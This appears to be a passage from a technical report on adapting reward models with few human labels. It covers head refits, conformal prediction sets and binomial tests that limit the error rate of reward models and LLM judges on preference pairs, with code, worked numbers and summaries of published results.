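PReF learned weights for each of 28 human volunteers from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons, choosing between ordinary GPT-4o responses and personalised versions. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that a few weights can capture some of a person's preferences, especially as the base functions came from simulated users. But it measures the quality of the personalised responses, not how accurately the reward model predicts choices between existing ones.

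The learned features in both studies came from large datasets with rater or user IDs. A team with 300 labels can't learn such features itself, so it would have to borrow them as well.

### Refits for a new domain or population

The closest test to a borrower's situation is a baseline in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on personalisation. The baseline freezes the 4,096 final features of a released Skywork reward model and fits one new linear head to the pooled labels of many people. On summaries of Reddit posts, the original model agreed with workers' labels 56.8% of the time. A head fitted to 2,000 labels from 20 workers raised this to 60.0%, and 3,000 labels raised it to 63.7%. On PRISM, about 2,500 labels raised accuracy from 58.0% to 62.5%.

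The averages come from 20 random splits, with standard deviations of about one point, so the gains are real. They also held for people who had supplied no labels. But these teams of raters supplied seven to ten times as many labels as a borrower with 300, and 2,000 labels added only three points on the summaries.

Bose and colleagues also adapted to individuals by learning several heads on the same frozen features and mixing them with weights for each person. With 50 comparisons from each new worker, accuracy on the summaries was 66% to 67%. With fewer than four comparisons per new person, accuracy on PRISM was 71.0%, a surprisingly large gain over the pooled head's 61.0%.

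Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labels, much closer to the few hundred a borrower would have. They fitted linear probes, simple classifiers on internal features, to ordinary language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and tested each probe on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy with 500 labels |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58–62% |
| UltraFeedback | 60–63% |
| Nectar | 75–80% |

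The dataset mattered far more than the model. HH-RLHF is the only one of the three with human labels, so its result is the most relevant to a panel of people. For the smallest model, fine-tuning a classifier on the same 500 labels, which also changes the network, did worse than the probe on HH-RLHF (57% versus 58%) and UltraFeedback (57% versus 62%) but better on Nectar (86% versus 75%).

Galatolo and Beloucif also varied the number of labels from 10 to 1,000, but for this test they reported the quality of a language model trained on the probe's labels rather than the probe's accuracy. The trained model won or tied against the model it started from in about 77% of comparisons with 250 labels and 81% with 500, and improved little with more. With fewer than 100 labels, it hardly improved.

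The probes were trained to classify single responses as chosen or rejected, so differences between prompts made their task harder. Subtracting one response's feature vector from the other's largely removes those differences, so a head refitted on the subtracted vectors might do better. The best features came from the middle and later-middle layers, not the last one. This may not hold for a reward model, whose training shapes its last layer for scoring, but a team with the weights can compare two or three layers by cross-validation.

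On PRISM, chosen and rejected responses had clearly different average features in a pretrained model, but this difference shrank or disappeared after the model's developers aligned it to other preferences. If reward model training has the same effect, the frozen features may no longer contain the information needed to predict a new group of raters' preferences, and in that case refitting the head can't recover it.

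If refitting the head isn't enough, the team has to change the network itself, which takes more labels. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that reads both responses in one prompt and predicts the letter of the better one. They fine-tuned it for new tasks with 1,000 to 10,000 labels. For summaries, 3,000 labels gave 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. They consider 1,000 to 3,000 labels enough for a good result.

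Much of that efficiency came from earlier training on responses without preference labels. In a separate test with 5,000 summary labels, accuracy was 56.5% without this earlier training, 67.4% when it used general responses that excluded summaries, and 74.7% when it used only summaries. Unlabelled responses from the borrower's own domain may therefore help, but only a team that can train the network could use them this way.

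The next table collects the tests that report accuracy on preference pairs.

| Test | What it fitted | Labels | Adapts to | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | 1,024 weights | 10 | One simulated person | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| Barreto and colleagues | 32 weights on learned features | 90 | One simulated person | 62.6% | 79.0% |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Linear probe | 500 | A dataset | – | 58–80% |
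| Bose and colleagues | 4,096 weights | 2,000 | A new domain | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | 4,096 weights | 3,000 | A new domain | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| Bose and colleagues | 4,096 weights | About 2,500 | A new population | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | The network | 3,000 | A new domain | – | 75.6% |

The "before" figure for the 32-weight model comes from the ordinary model. None of these tests combined a few hundred labels with a penalty for moving away from the original head, so whether a refit helps with that many labels is still unknown, and each borrower would need to test it.

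### When to accept a refit

The refit should replace the temperature-only model only if it lowers log loss on held-out prompts and the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero. The `gain` array holds the difference in log loss for each pair, and the bootstrap over prompts gives the interval. The interval is slightly too narrow because the five fits share most of their data, which is another reason to reject the refit in borderline cases.

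This rule will often reject a refit that works. Suppose the correction is exactly right and moves the log-odds by 0.5 on a typical pair, enough to raise a probability from 60% to 71%. With an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, the expected gain in log loss is $0.2\times0.5^2/2=0.025$, and the difference on a single pair has a standard deviation of about 0.22. With 160 labels, the 95% interval is about ±0.035, and the refit passes 29% of the time. With 500 labels, it passes about 70% of the time. A real correction also contains estimation errors, so it passes less often, and a team with 160 fitting labels will probably keep the temperature.

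Accuracy is a useful second check if the team looks only at held-out pairs whose order the refit reverses. Suppose it reverses 24 of 160 pairs, and raters agree with the new order on 15 and the old order on 9. Accuracy across all 160 pairs rises by almost 4 points, but 24 coin flips would give 15 or more heads about 15% of the time. Reading the 24 pairs may be more informative than this test, since a common pattern, such as shorter answers or fewer caveats, is easier to trust than scattered reversals.

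An accepted refit needs a new temperature. The old one was fitted to the old margins, and the refit's slope was fitted to the same pairs as the correction, so the new margins are usually too large on new pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif saw a related problem when keeping only the pairs on which their probes were most confident barely improved accuracy. A temperature can't fix that, because it can correct the average size of the margins without making them better at separating reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

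The team can fit this temperature on the calibration set, since a temperature doesn't interfere with the conformal threshold. But the team first has to accept or reject the refit using only the fitting labels. If the fresh temperature is 3 or 4, the correction probably overfitted, and the team should return to the temperature-only model and collect new calibration labels.

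## Prediction sets and abstention for preference pairs

Split conformal prediction, the method behind the conformal threshold, guarantees how often the answers it keeps for a new pair include the rater's choice. The guarantee holds for any reward model, however badly calibrated, but with a poor model the method will keep both answers on most pairs.

### Setting the threshold

The method needs a number that is large when the model is badly wrong. For a preference pair, this can be minus the margin in favour of the response the rater chose. If the model scores A 2 points above B, the number is −2 when the rater chose A and +2 when the rater chose B. Call this number the surprise, and let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the team will tolerate. The recipe follows Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

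1. Compute the surprise for each of the $n$ calibration pairs and sort the values from lowest to highest.
2. Take the value at position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, $q$. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new pair with margin $z$ in favour of A, keep A if $-z\le q$ and keep B if $z\le q$.

With 200 calibration pairs and $\alpha=0.10$, the position is $201\times0.9=180.9$, rounded up to 181, which is 20th from the top. The largest values come from pairs in which a rater overruled a large margin, so for most reward models $q$ is the 20th-largest margin that a rater overruled. If $q$ is 1.6, a new pair with a margin of 2.3 gets the set {A}, and one with a margin of −0.9 gets {A, B}.

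```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

# z: margin, first response minus second; y: 1 if the rater chose the first
s = np.sort(np.where(y == 1, -z, z))
n, alpha = len(s), 0.10
k = int(np.ceil((n + 1) * (1 - alpha)))    # 181 when n is 200
# stricter: 90% confidence that this one threshold reaches its target
# k = next(j for j in range(1, n + 1)
#          if beta.cdf(1 - alpha, j, n + 1 - j) <= 0.10)
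q = s[k - 1] if k <= n else np.inf

def answers(z_new):
    return [r for r, m in (("A", z_new), ("B", -z_new)) if -m <= q]
```

Angelopoulos and Bates start instead with one minus the predicted probability of the true label. This score rises whenever the surprise rises, so it produces the same sets. Their second method, adaptive prediction sets, works well with many labels but fails for preference pairs, which have only two. It adds up the predicted probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, so the sum is 1 whenever the rater chose the answer the model rated less likely. If that happened in at least 20 of the 200 calibration pairs, the threshold is 1 and every new pair gets both answers.

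### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pair are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are pairs drawn at random without replacement from a fixed log of requests, although those draws aren't quite independent.

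Put the new pair's surprise together with the $n$ calibration values and rank all $n+1$ of them. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new value equally likely to hold each rank from 1 to $n+1$. The set contains the rater's choice exactly when the new surprise is at most $q$, the $k$-th smallest calibration value. That happens exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration values lie below it, which means that its rank is at most $k$. Therefore

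$$P(\text{the set contains the rater's choice})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

For $n=200$ this is $181/201$, or 90.05%. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The guarantee holds whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and whatever the size of the margins or the reward model's accuracy. It does require that the team fixed the scoring rule without favouring the calibration pairs, and that new pairs come from the same source, including the same group of raters. If thirty people supplied the calibration labels, the guarantee covers the next label from a randomly chosen member of that group, and it extends to the public only as far as the thirty represent the public. Leakage and changes in traffic can also break exchangeability.

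### One answer, two answers or none

The set for a new pair depends on the size of its margin and on the sign of the threshold.

| Threshold | Size of the margin | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or above | At most $q$ | {A, B} |
| Zero or above | Above $q$ | The higher-scored response |
| Below zero | Smaller than the size of $q$ | Empty |
| Below zero | At least the size of $q$ | The higher-scored response |

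A prediction set contains both responses when the margin between their scores is too small to rule either out. If it contains only one, that is the higher-scored response, because a preference for the other would have been too surprising.

For preference pairs, an empty set is a sign that the model is more accurate than the target requires. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which sorts statements into several classes, treats an empty set in the usual way, as a sign that an item is too unusual for any class. With preference pairs, a set can be empty only if the threshold is below zero, which happens only when raters agreed with the model on at least $k$ calibration pairs, here 181 of 200. The model can then reach 90% coverage while giving no answer on the pairs it scores closest.

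Few reward models come near that accuracy on human labels. Even the proprietary model in *DualEval*, which beat the public one in every subject, reached only 87.5% in mathematics, its best subject. Empty sets do appear if the team picks a low coverage target, such as 70% for a model that is right on 72% of pairs. Replacing each empty set with the higher-scored response is harmless, since adding an answer can't lower coverage.

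When the threshold $q$ is zero or above, the procedure therefore amounts to answering if the margin is larger than $q$ in either direction and abstaining otherwise. The next table applies this rule to the invented reliability diagram for 300 pairs, in which the model was right 69% of the time. The calculation assumes that confidence is spread evenly and agreement is constant within each bin.

| Target coverage | Threshold | Pairs with one answer |
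|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.65 | 75% |
| 90% | 1.61 | 47% |
| 95% | 2.40 | 28% |
| 99% | 4.08 | 6% |

In this example, prediction sets with a 90% target give a single answer for fewer than half the pairs, and raters would reject 21% of those answers. The error rate is above 10% because a set with both responses can't miss, so every miss falls on a pair with a single answer. Bounding the error rate among single answers takes a different calculation.

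Papers on abstention often use "coverage" for the share of pairs that a system decides. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) and *SCOPE* (2026), both about language models that judge pairs, use the word this way, as do Peng and colleagues when they plot WildReward's accuracy against its margin cut-off. Coverage in this sense falls as the threshold rises, whereas coverage of the rater's choice increases.

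### What a temperature adds

Applying a temperature divides the margins and the conformal threshold by the same number, so every prediction set stays the same. This is true of any cut-off chosen on labelled pairs. With a temperature of 2, the threshold falls from 1.61 to 0.805 and the stated probability at the threshold falls from 83% to 69%, but the same 47% of pairs get a single answer.

A team may still want both repairs, the temperature to give users the probability that people prefer A and the threshold to decide whether the system should answer. Fitting a single temperature will never let the system settle more pairs, because it doesn't change which pairs have the largest margins. Refitting the head, correcting for length or fitting a separate temperature for each category can change that, but the team then has to recompute the threshold from the new margins.

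### How much coverage varies with 200 labels

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new pairs, but a team has only one calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few pairs where the label disagrees with the reward model, the threshold will be too low for every new pair it is applied to.

For independent pairs with continuous margins, the size of this effect follows from a short argument. Let $F(s)$ be the share of all future pairs with a surprise of at most $s$. A threshold $q$ then has a true coverage of $F(q)$. Applying $F$ to the calibration values turns them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so $F(q)$ behaves like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which follows a Beta distribution:

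$$F(q)\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

With 200 labels and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(181, 20) distribution, with a mean of 0.9005 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Coverage lies between 86% and 93% in nine cases out of ten, and falls below 90% almost half the time.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the average coverage of intervals around language models' ratings rose to 90%, and coverage varied less, as the calibration set grew.

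A borrower with 200 labels can take a later value from the sorted list instead. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that an average over hypothetical calibration sets gives little information about the one predictor a user has, and propose a guarantee for that predictor. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) traces this idea back to the tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks.

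The team looks for the smallest position $k$ at which Beta$(k, n+1-k)$ has at most a 10% chance of lying below 0.90. For 200 labels this is the 186th value, the 15th from the top. The 185th would leave a 14% chance of coverage below 0.90. Using the 186th raises average coverage to 92.5%, so the team abstains on somewhat more pairs in exchange for the added confidence.

High coverage targets need a minimum number of labels. For 99% coverage, the threshold's position in the list is $\lceil0.99(n+1)\rceil$, which exceeds $n$ whenever $n$ is below 99. With 98 labels, no value in the list is high enough, so the threshold is infinite and every pair gets both answers. With exactly 99, the threshold is the value for the single most surprising label, so one labeling error could determine it. Being 90% confident of 99% coverage takes at least 230 labels, because the largest of $n$ values gives less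 than 99% coverage with probability $0.99^n$.

### Separate thresholds for categories

Coverage is also an average over kinds of pairs. A threshold might leave one answer in the prediction set for half the coding pairs and half the mathematics pairs, and both answers for the rest. If raters reject the single answer 30% of the time in coding and 10% of the time in mathematics, coverage is 85% for coding and 95% for mathematics. With equal numbers of each, overall coverage is 90%, which matches the team's target.

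No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual pair without further assumptions. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this impossibility with coverage for a given calibration set, which the later position in the list provides. The team can also get coverage within each of a few categories by sorting the calibration pairs into categories, using only information available before labeling, and computing a separate threshold from each category's labels. The rank argument then applies within each category.

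The price is that each threshold rests on fewer labels.

| Labels in the category | Position for 90% on average | Standard deviation of coverage | Position for 90% coverage with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37th | 4.6 points | 39th |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 95th |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 points | 186th |
| 400 | 361st | 1.5 points | 369th |

Dividing 200 labels evenly among five categories leaves 40 in each. Each category's true coverage then has a 5% chance of falling below 82%, and there is a 23% chance that this happens in at least one of the five. Restoring the standard deviation of coverage to 2.1 points in every category takes 1,000 labels, or 200 per category. If a category has fewer than 22 labels, even using its largest calibration score as the threshold can't give 90% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. With fewer than nine, the standard conformal threshold is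 infinite.

Shrinkage improved the slopes for small categories, but it doesn't help here because a threshold pulled towards the pooled value loses its guarantee. A team with 200 labels should probably use one threshold for everything, or set a separate one only for the category where a wrong answer does the most harm. It can label extra pairs from that category without reweighting, as long as it draws them at random within the category and uses them only for that category's threshold.

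### Observed choices and hidden rewards

The prediction sets cover the choice a rater records, but people who use reward models often care about something else, such as which response is really better or how raters would split. If 60% of raters prefer A, the set {A} misses the recorded choice 40% of the time, even though A is the more popular response. The recorded choice also doesn't show what share of raters prefer A.

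Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, study sets for hidden quantities of this kind. They point out that no valid set can exist without extra structure, so they assume a known forward model, a formula that gives the distribution of the observations for every possible hidden value. Their method, LatentCP, first builds ordinary prediction sets that miss the observed label at most a share $\gamma$ of the time, with $\gamma$ smaller than the final tolerance $\alpha$. It then keeps each candidate hidden value under which labels outside the set have probability at most $\gamma/\alpha$.

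Markov's inequality limits how often this test rejects the true hidden value. Under the true value, the probability that a label falls outside the set averages at most $\gamma$. Since this probability is never negative, it exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply the method to preferences, with the Bradley-Terry model as the forward model. The hidden value is the difference in true reward between the two responses, $m$. When the label set is {A}, the values that survive are

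$$m\ge\log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

When the set is {A, B} or empty, no value is ruled out. The tests on human preferences used $\alpha=0.30$ and $\gamma=0.04$. The limit is then 1.87, so a set {A} means that raters would choose A at least 87% of the time, but with a guarantee of only 70%. Setting $\gamma=\alpha/2$ is more useful for a borrower and puts the limit at zero. If the team builds label sets with 95% coverage, it can claim that at least half of raters would choose the answer in any single-answer set, and this claim will be false for at most 10% of all pairs.

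The guarantee assumes that the preference model is correct. For a single pair, this assumption is weaker than it sounds, because the Bradley-Terry model can match any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing the right reward margin. The model can't be wrong if "true reward" only means the log-odds of what raters record, but it can be wrong if "true reward" means what careful raters prefer, since the recorded labels include careless ones.

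Liu and colleagues give the price of such an error. Let $\Delta$ be the average distance between the actual choice probabilities and those that the model derives from the true rewards. The chance of missing the hidden value is then at most

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right).$$

If careless clicks cause labelers to choose the better response 77% of the time instead of 80% on every pair, $\Delta$ is 0.03. With the settings above, the guaranteed coverage then falls from 70% to 47.5%.

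These are worst cases. In a simulation with real prompts, six responses per prompt and synthetic rewards, sets with a 70% guarantee contained the true rewards 97.5% of the time. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a tenth of the rankings raised coverage to 98%. Sets that exceed their target by this much are safe but less informative than they could be.

Liu and colleagues use the sets to train a language model, not to judge pairs. For a training pair with the set {A}, their objective pushes the preference probability towards $1-\gamma/\alpha$, or 87%, whereas ordinary training on a label for A would push it towards 100%. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses conformal sets in training, to give less weight to preference pairs with unreliable answers.

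### Intervals around ratings

A reward model trained on ratings can return an interval for each response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small head to a released reward model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating. The quantiles divide the rating scale into segments with roughly equal probability. For each calibration response, the method finds the smallest $k$ for which the narrowest block of $k$ neighbouring segments contains the actual rating. The threshold is again the value at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the proof is the same rank argument.

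Pan and colleagues' proof covers the next observed rating, although they describe their target as an unobserved "ground-truth reward". Similarly, the conformal lower limit that Park and colleagues give for process reward models applies to measured success rates. Covering the hidden quality behind a rating would require a forward model from that quality to ratings.

The model seems to be more reliable on responses with narrower intervals. On HelpSteer, the average error was 0.42 points for the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.60 for a random half. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the actual rating, so their results don't test the 90% coverage. They propose shrinking the training signal from responses with wide intervals, but their experiments only test how well the model predicts ratings.

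### Tests on preference pairs

No published study seems to have tested these sets on a released pairwise reward model with fresh human labels. The closest test is an experiment in *LatentCP-DPO* on HelpSteer2's human preferences. It scored responses with the implicit reward of a half-billion-parameter language model trained directly on preferences. This reward is the log of the ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability before. For each of three training runs, Liu and colleagues set a 90% threshold on 500 pairs and tested it on 1,200 others.

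| Training method | Accuracy | Coverage | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimization | 58.4% | 88.25% | 1.67 |
| LatentCP-DPO | 59.7% | 89.00% | 1.66 |

Both coverages are slightly low, but chance can explain that. With 500 calibration labels, coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and measuring it on 1,200 pairs adds sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The sets average 1.67 answers, so a third of the pairs got one answer. All the misses fall on that third, so raters rejected about one in three of the single answers. The guarantee held about as well as theory predicts, but the model is too weak for its answers to be very useful.

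Prediction sets can also lose their value when language models give the ratings. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) built sets for scores from 1 to 5. When Llama-3.1-70B rated the coherence of summaries, a 90% target gave 94.7% coverage, and the average set contained 3.04 of the five scores. Targets of 85% and 80% both gave 94.5% coverage and an average of 2.98 scores, probably because whole-number ratings tie so often that the threshold can't move in small steps. A reward model's margins rarely tie, so its threshold can follow the target closely.

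A team can check whether the prediction sets will be informative before using any calibration labels. It can set a provisional threshold with the fitting labels, then score a few thousand unlabelled pairs and calculate the share whose margin exceeds the threshold. If the model would decide only a tenth of the pairs at the chosen target, the team can lower the target, try refitting the head or look for another reward model.

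## Bounding the error rate among accepted comparisons

A 90% coverage target allows misses on 10% of all pairs, all of them among the single answers. If the system gives a single answer on only 40% of pairs, up to a quarter of those answers can be wrong. A team that acts on these answers without asking a person needs to limit the selective error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the pairs on which the system commits:

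$$\text{selective error rate}=\frac{P(\text{the system commits and is wrong})}{P(\text{the system commits})}.$$

A coverage guarantee limits the share of all comparisons that are both accepted and wrong. The error rate among accepted comparisons is that share divided by the fraction accepted, so it can be higher. In the invented reliability diagram, raters rejected 18% of the model's picks even in the most confident bin. If agreement is constant within each bin, no cut-off on the margin can bring the error rate among accepted comparisons down to 10%, and a method that enforces that limit should make the system abstain on every comparison.

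### Testing cut-offs from strict to lax

Jung and colleagues developed a method for limiting the selective error rate of language models that judge pairs. Applied to a reward model's margins, with a 10% limit and 90% confidence, it works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, fix a list of cut-offs from strict to lax.
2. At the strictest cut-off, count the calibration pairs whose margin is at least that large in either direction, and count how many of them the model got wrong.
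3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still occur with a probability of at least 10%.
4. If the bound is at most 10%, repeat the test at the next cut-off. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution, so the calibration pairs must be independent draws, ideally one per prompt. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, 22 accepted pairs are enough if there are no errors, because $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$. If there is one error, 38 accepted pairs are needed, and a sample of 100 can include up to five errors.

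Here is an invented example with 200 calibration pairs. The last column belongs to a second method, SCOPE.

| Smallest margin accepted | Accepted pairs | Errors | Upper bound | Errors SCOPE allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 25.0% | – |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 7.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 8.6% | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 9.1% | 9 |
| 2 | 130 | 10 | 11.6% | 12 |
| 1 | 165 | 17 | 14.0% | 15 |

If the list starts at a margin of 5, the test passes three times, fails at 2 and returns a cut-off of 3, which accepts half the pairs. If it starts at 7, the test fails at once and the system abstains on everything, because eight pairs are too few to show an error rate below 10% even if the model gets them all right. Jung and colleagues suggest starting from a very high confidence, such as 0.999, but don't mention a minimum number of accepted pairs.

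The team has to fix the starting point beforehand, because trying several and keeping one that works would give a bad cut-off several chances to pass. With a fixed list, the procedure can end at a cut-off whose true error rate is above 10% only if the first such cut-off on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. This guarantee holds even if errors don't become rarer as the margin grows, although the test may then stop too early.

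The fitting labels can help choose the starting threshold because they are separate from the calibration set. If the starting threshold accepts 40 calibration pairs, the test allows one error. It then passes 81% of the time if the true error rate at that threshold is 2%, but only 40% of the time if the rate is 5%. With a laxer starting threshold that accepts 100 pairs at the same 5% error rate, the test passes 62% of the time.

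```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom

# z: margin, first response minus second; y: 1 if the rater chose the first
# cuts: fixed list of margin sizes, from strict to lax
size, wrong = np.abs(z), (z > 0) != (y == 1)
alpha, delta = 0.10, 0.10
cut = np.inf                               # abstain on everything
for c in cuts:
    kept = size >= c
    if binom.cdf(wrong[kept].sum(), kept.sum(), alpha) > delta:
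        break
    cut = c
```

### SCOPE's looser rule

*SCOPE*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a simpler rule. It takes the laxest cut-off at which

$$\text{errors}\le 0.1\times\text{accepted pairs}-1.$$

This allows nine errors in 100 accepted pairs, compared with five for the binomial test. In the example, it selects a cut-off of 2 and accepts 65% of the pairs instead of 50%. It also doesn't require choosing a starting point, because a failure at a strict cut-off doesn't matter if a laxer one meets the condition.

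The binomial test guarantees that at least nine calibration sets in ten will produce a cut-off with a true selective error rate of at most 10%. SCOPE guarantees only that the rate is at most 10% on average over calibration sets and new pairs, so the cut-off from one particular set could have an error rate well above the limit. Even if a cut-off fixed in advance gives nine errors in 100 accepted comparisons, the true rate could be almost 14% at the 90% confidence level. The binomial test's guarantee is more useful for a team that will calibrate once and then use the same cut-off for months.

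### A gap in SCOPE's proof

SCOPE's proof assigns each accepted pair a value of 0.9 if the model is wrong and −0.1 if it is right, and each abstention a value of 0. If the expected value for a new pair is at most zero, the selective error rate is at most 10%. The rule keeps the calibration pairs' total at or below −1. A new pair adds at most 0.9, so the total including the new pair stays below zero.

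The proof then uses exchangeability to set the expected value for the new pair equal to the average over all these pairs. But only the calibration pairs were used to choose the cut-off, so the new pair is not exchangeable with them at that cut-off. If this step were correct, a cut-off would on average perform as well on new pairs as on the pairs used to choose it.

Standard conformal risk control, the method SCOPE adapts, avoids this problem by using a loss that never rises as the cut-off becomes stricter. The cut-off chosen without the new pair is then at least as cautious as one chosen with it. SCOPE's total can rise or fall, because a stricter cut-off may remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. SCOPE acknowledges this when explaining why it picks the laxest qualifying cut-off, but its proof doesn't address it.

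A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose the model is wrong on 11% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. Every cut-off then has a selective error rate of 11%. SCOPE will still sometimes accept pairs, because the ten most confident calibration pairs contain no error 31% of the time, which is enough to satisfy its rule. The error rate is 11% whenever it accepts any pairs, so the average can't be 10% or less. The binomial test can also wrongly accept a cut-off here, but for at most one calibration set in ten.

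SCOPE took its rule from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, whose proof contains the same step. No critic seems to have challenged SCOPE by name, but other researchers have studied the underlying problem. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss isn't monotone. He analyses nearly the same rule, without the "−1", and proves that it works up to an extra term,

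$$\frac{2\times0.9\times\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

for a 10% limit. Here $K$ is the largest number of places by which the cut-off moves in the sorted list when someone removes one pair. $K$ tends to be small when confidence ranks errors well, because the running error rate then crosses 10% cleanly instead of hovering around it.

This term should be divided by the acceptance rate before it is added to the selective error rate, because the proof bounds an average over all items, including abstentions. Angelopoulos adds it without dividing. With 200 labels, an average $K$ of 5 and half the pairs accepted, the guaranteed limit would be about 19% instead of 10%. The actual excess over the target can be much smaller. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos estimated the term at 0.006. The uncorrected rule's average accuracy was just below its 90% target, while a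 high-confidence method stayed above the target but accepted fewer images.

In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) found that the excess for a fixed list of $m$ cut-offs is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 20 cut-offs and 200 labels, this is 0.12 before any constant factor. A worst-case guarantee on the average is therefore weak at a borrower's sample size, and the binomial test is the safer choice.

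### Tests with language-model judges

Jung and colleagues tested their method on three datasets of human preferences, with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data. They used a cascade of three judges, in which doubtful pairs went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5, and those still in doubt went to GPT-4. To keep the overall confidence at 90%, they allotted each judge's test a third of the allowed 10% chance of failure. For comparison, they used GPT-4 alone with the most lenient cut-off whose observed error was below the limit, with no allowance for chance.

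| Dataset | Calibration labels | Target agreement | Accepted by cascade | Splits in which cascade met the target | Accepted by GPT-4, no allowance for chance | Splits in which GPT-4 met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 500 | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| ChatArena | 500 | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Auto-J | 392 | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

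Without the allowance for chance, the cut-off met its target about half the time. Trusting GPT-4's stated confidence was worse on ChatArena, where it accepted 95% of pairs and met the target in 0.1% of splits.

The TL;DR labels were majority votes, which are easier to match than one person's choice. On ChatArena, Jung and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair and found that an average of 90% of raters agreed with the majority on accepted pairs, compared with 82% on the others. The system was therefore abstaining on pairs that people also disagreed about more. But even a judge that always sided with the majority would disagree with about one rater in ten on the accepted pairs. For a borrower with one label per pair, a 10% error limit may be close to the lowest any model can achieve.

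*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used a learned confidence score in the same procedure, again with 500 labels and 1,000 splits. With one cascade, the procedure met an 85% target in 94.8% of splits on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but only 79.2% on TL;DR and 51.6% on HH-RLHF. Noise in the test sets may explain part of the shortfall, because a valid cut-off can still miss the target on a small sample. Even so, the HH-RLHF result is a reason to check a cut-off on fresh labels when a mistake would have serious consequences.

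The *SCOPE* experiments used 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three benchmarks and calibrated on half of them. Over 1,000 splits, four judges had average selective error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% at a 10% limit. The acceptance rate ranged from 24.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, to 98.3%, for a 32-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench. With 1,000 calibration pairs, the gap in the proof did not visibly push average error above the limit. However, with averages this close to the limit, individual splits could easily exceed it.

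The paper reports that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many pairs as a plain cut-off on the observed error rate. The plain cut-off used the judge's ordinary probability, whereas SCOPE used a score averaged over both orders of the responses. SCOPE also used a stricter rule for accepting pairs, so the gain must come from the better score.

### Combining judges and choosing among many responses

Two papers from August 2026 extend these methods. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* combines several judges by averaging their scores or by majority vote. It tested them on 1,800 human-labelled pairs from three dialogue datasets. Its "risk" is the share of all pairs that the system decides wrongly, so its 10% limit is ordinary 90% coverage. Dividing the risk by the acceptance rate gives the approximate selective error rate:

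| Dataset | One judge: accepted | One judge: selective error | Three votes from one model: accepted | Three votes: selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 81.5% | 12% | 97.3% | 10% |
| DREAM | 46.3% | 20% | 56.6% | 14% |
| MSC | 34.6% | 30% | 49.5% | 20% |

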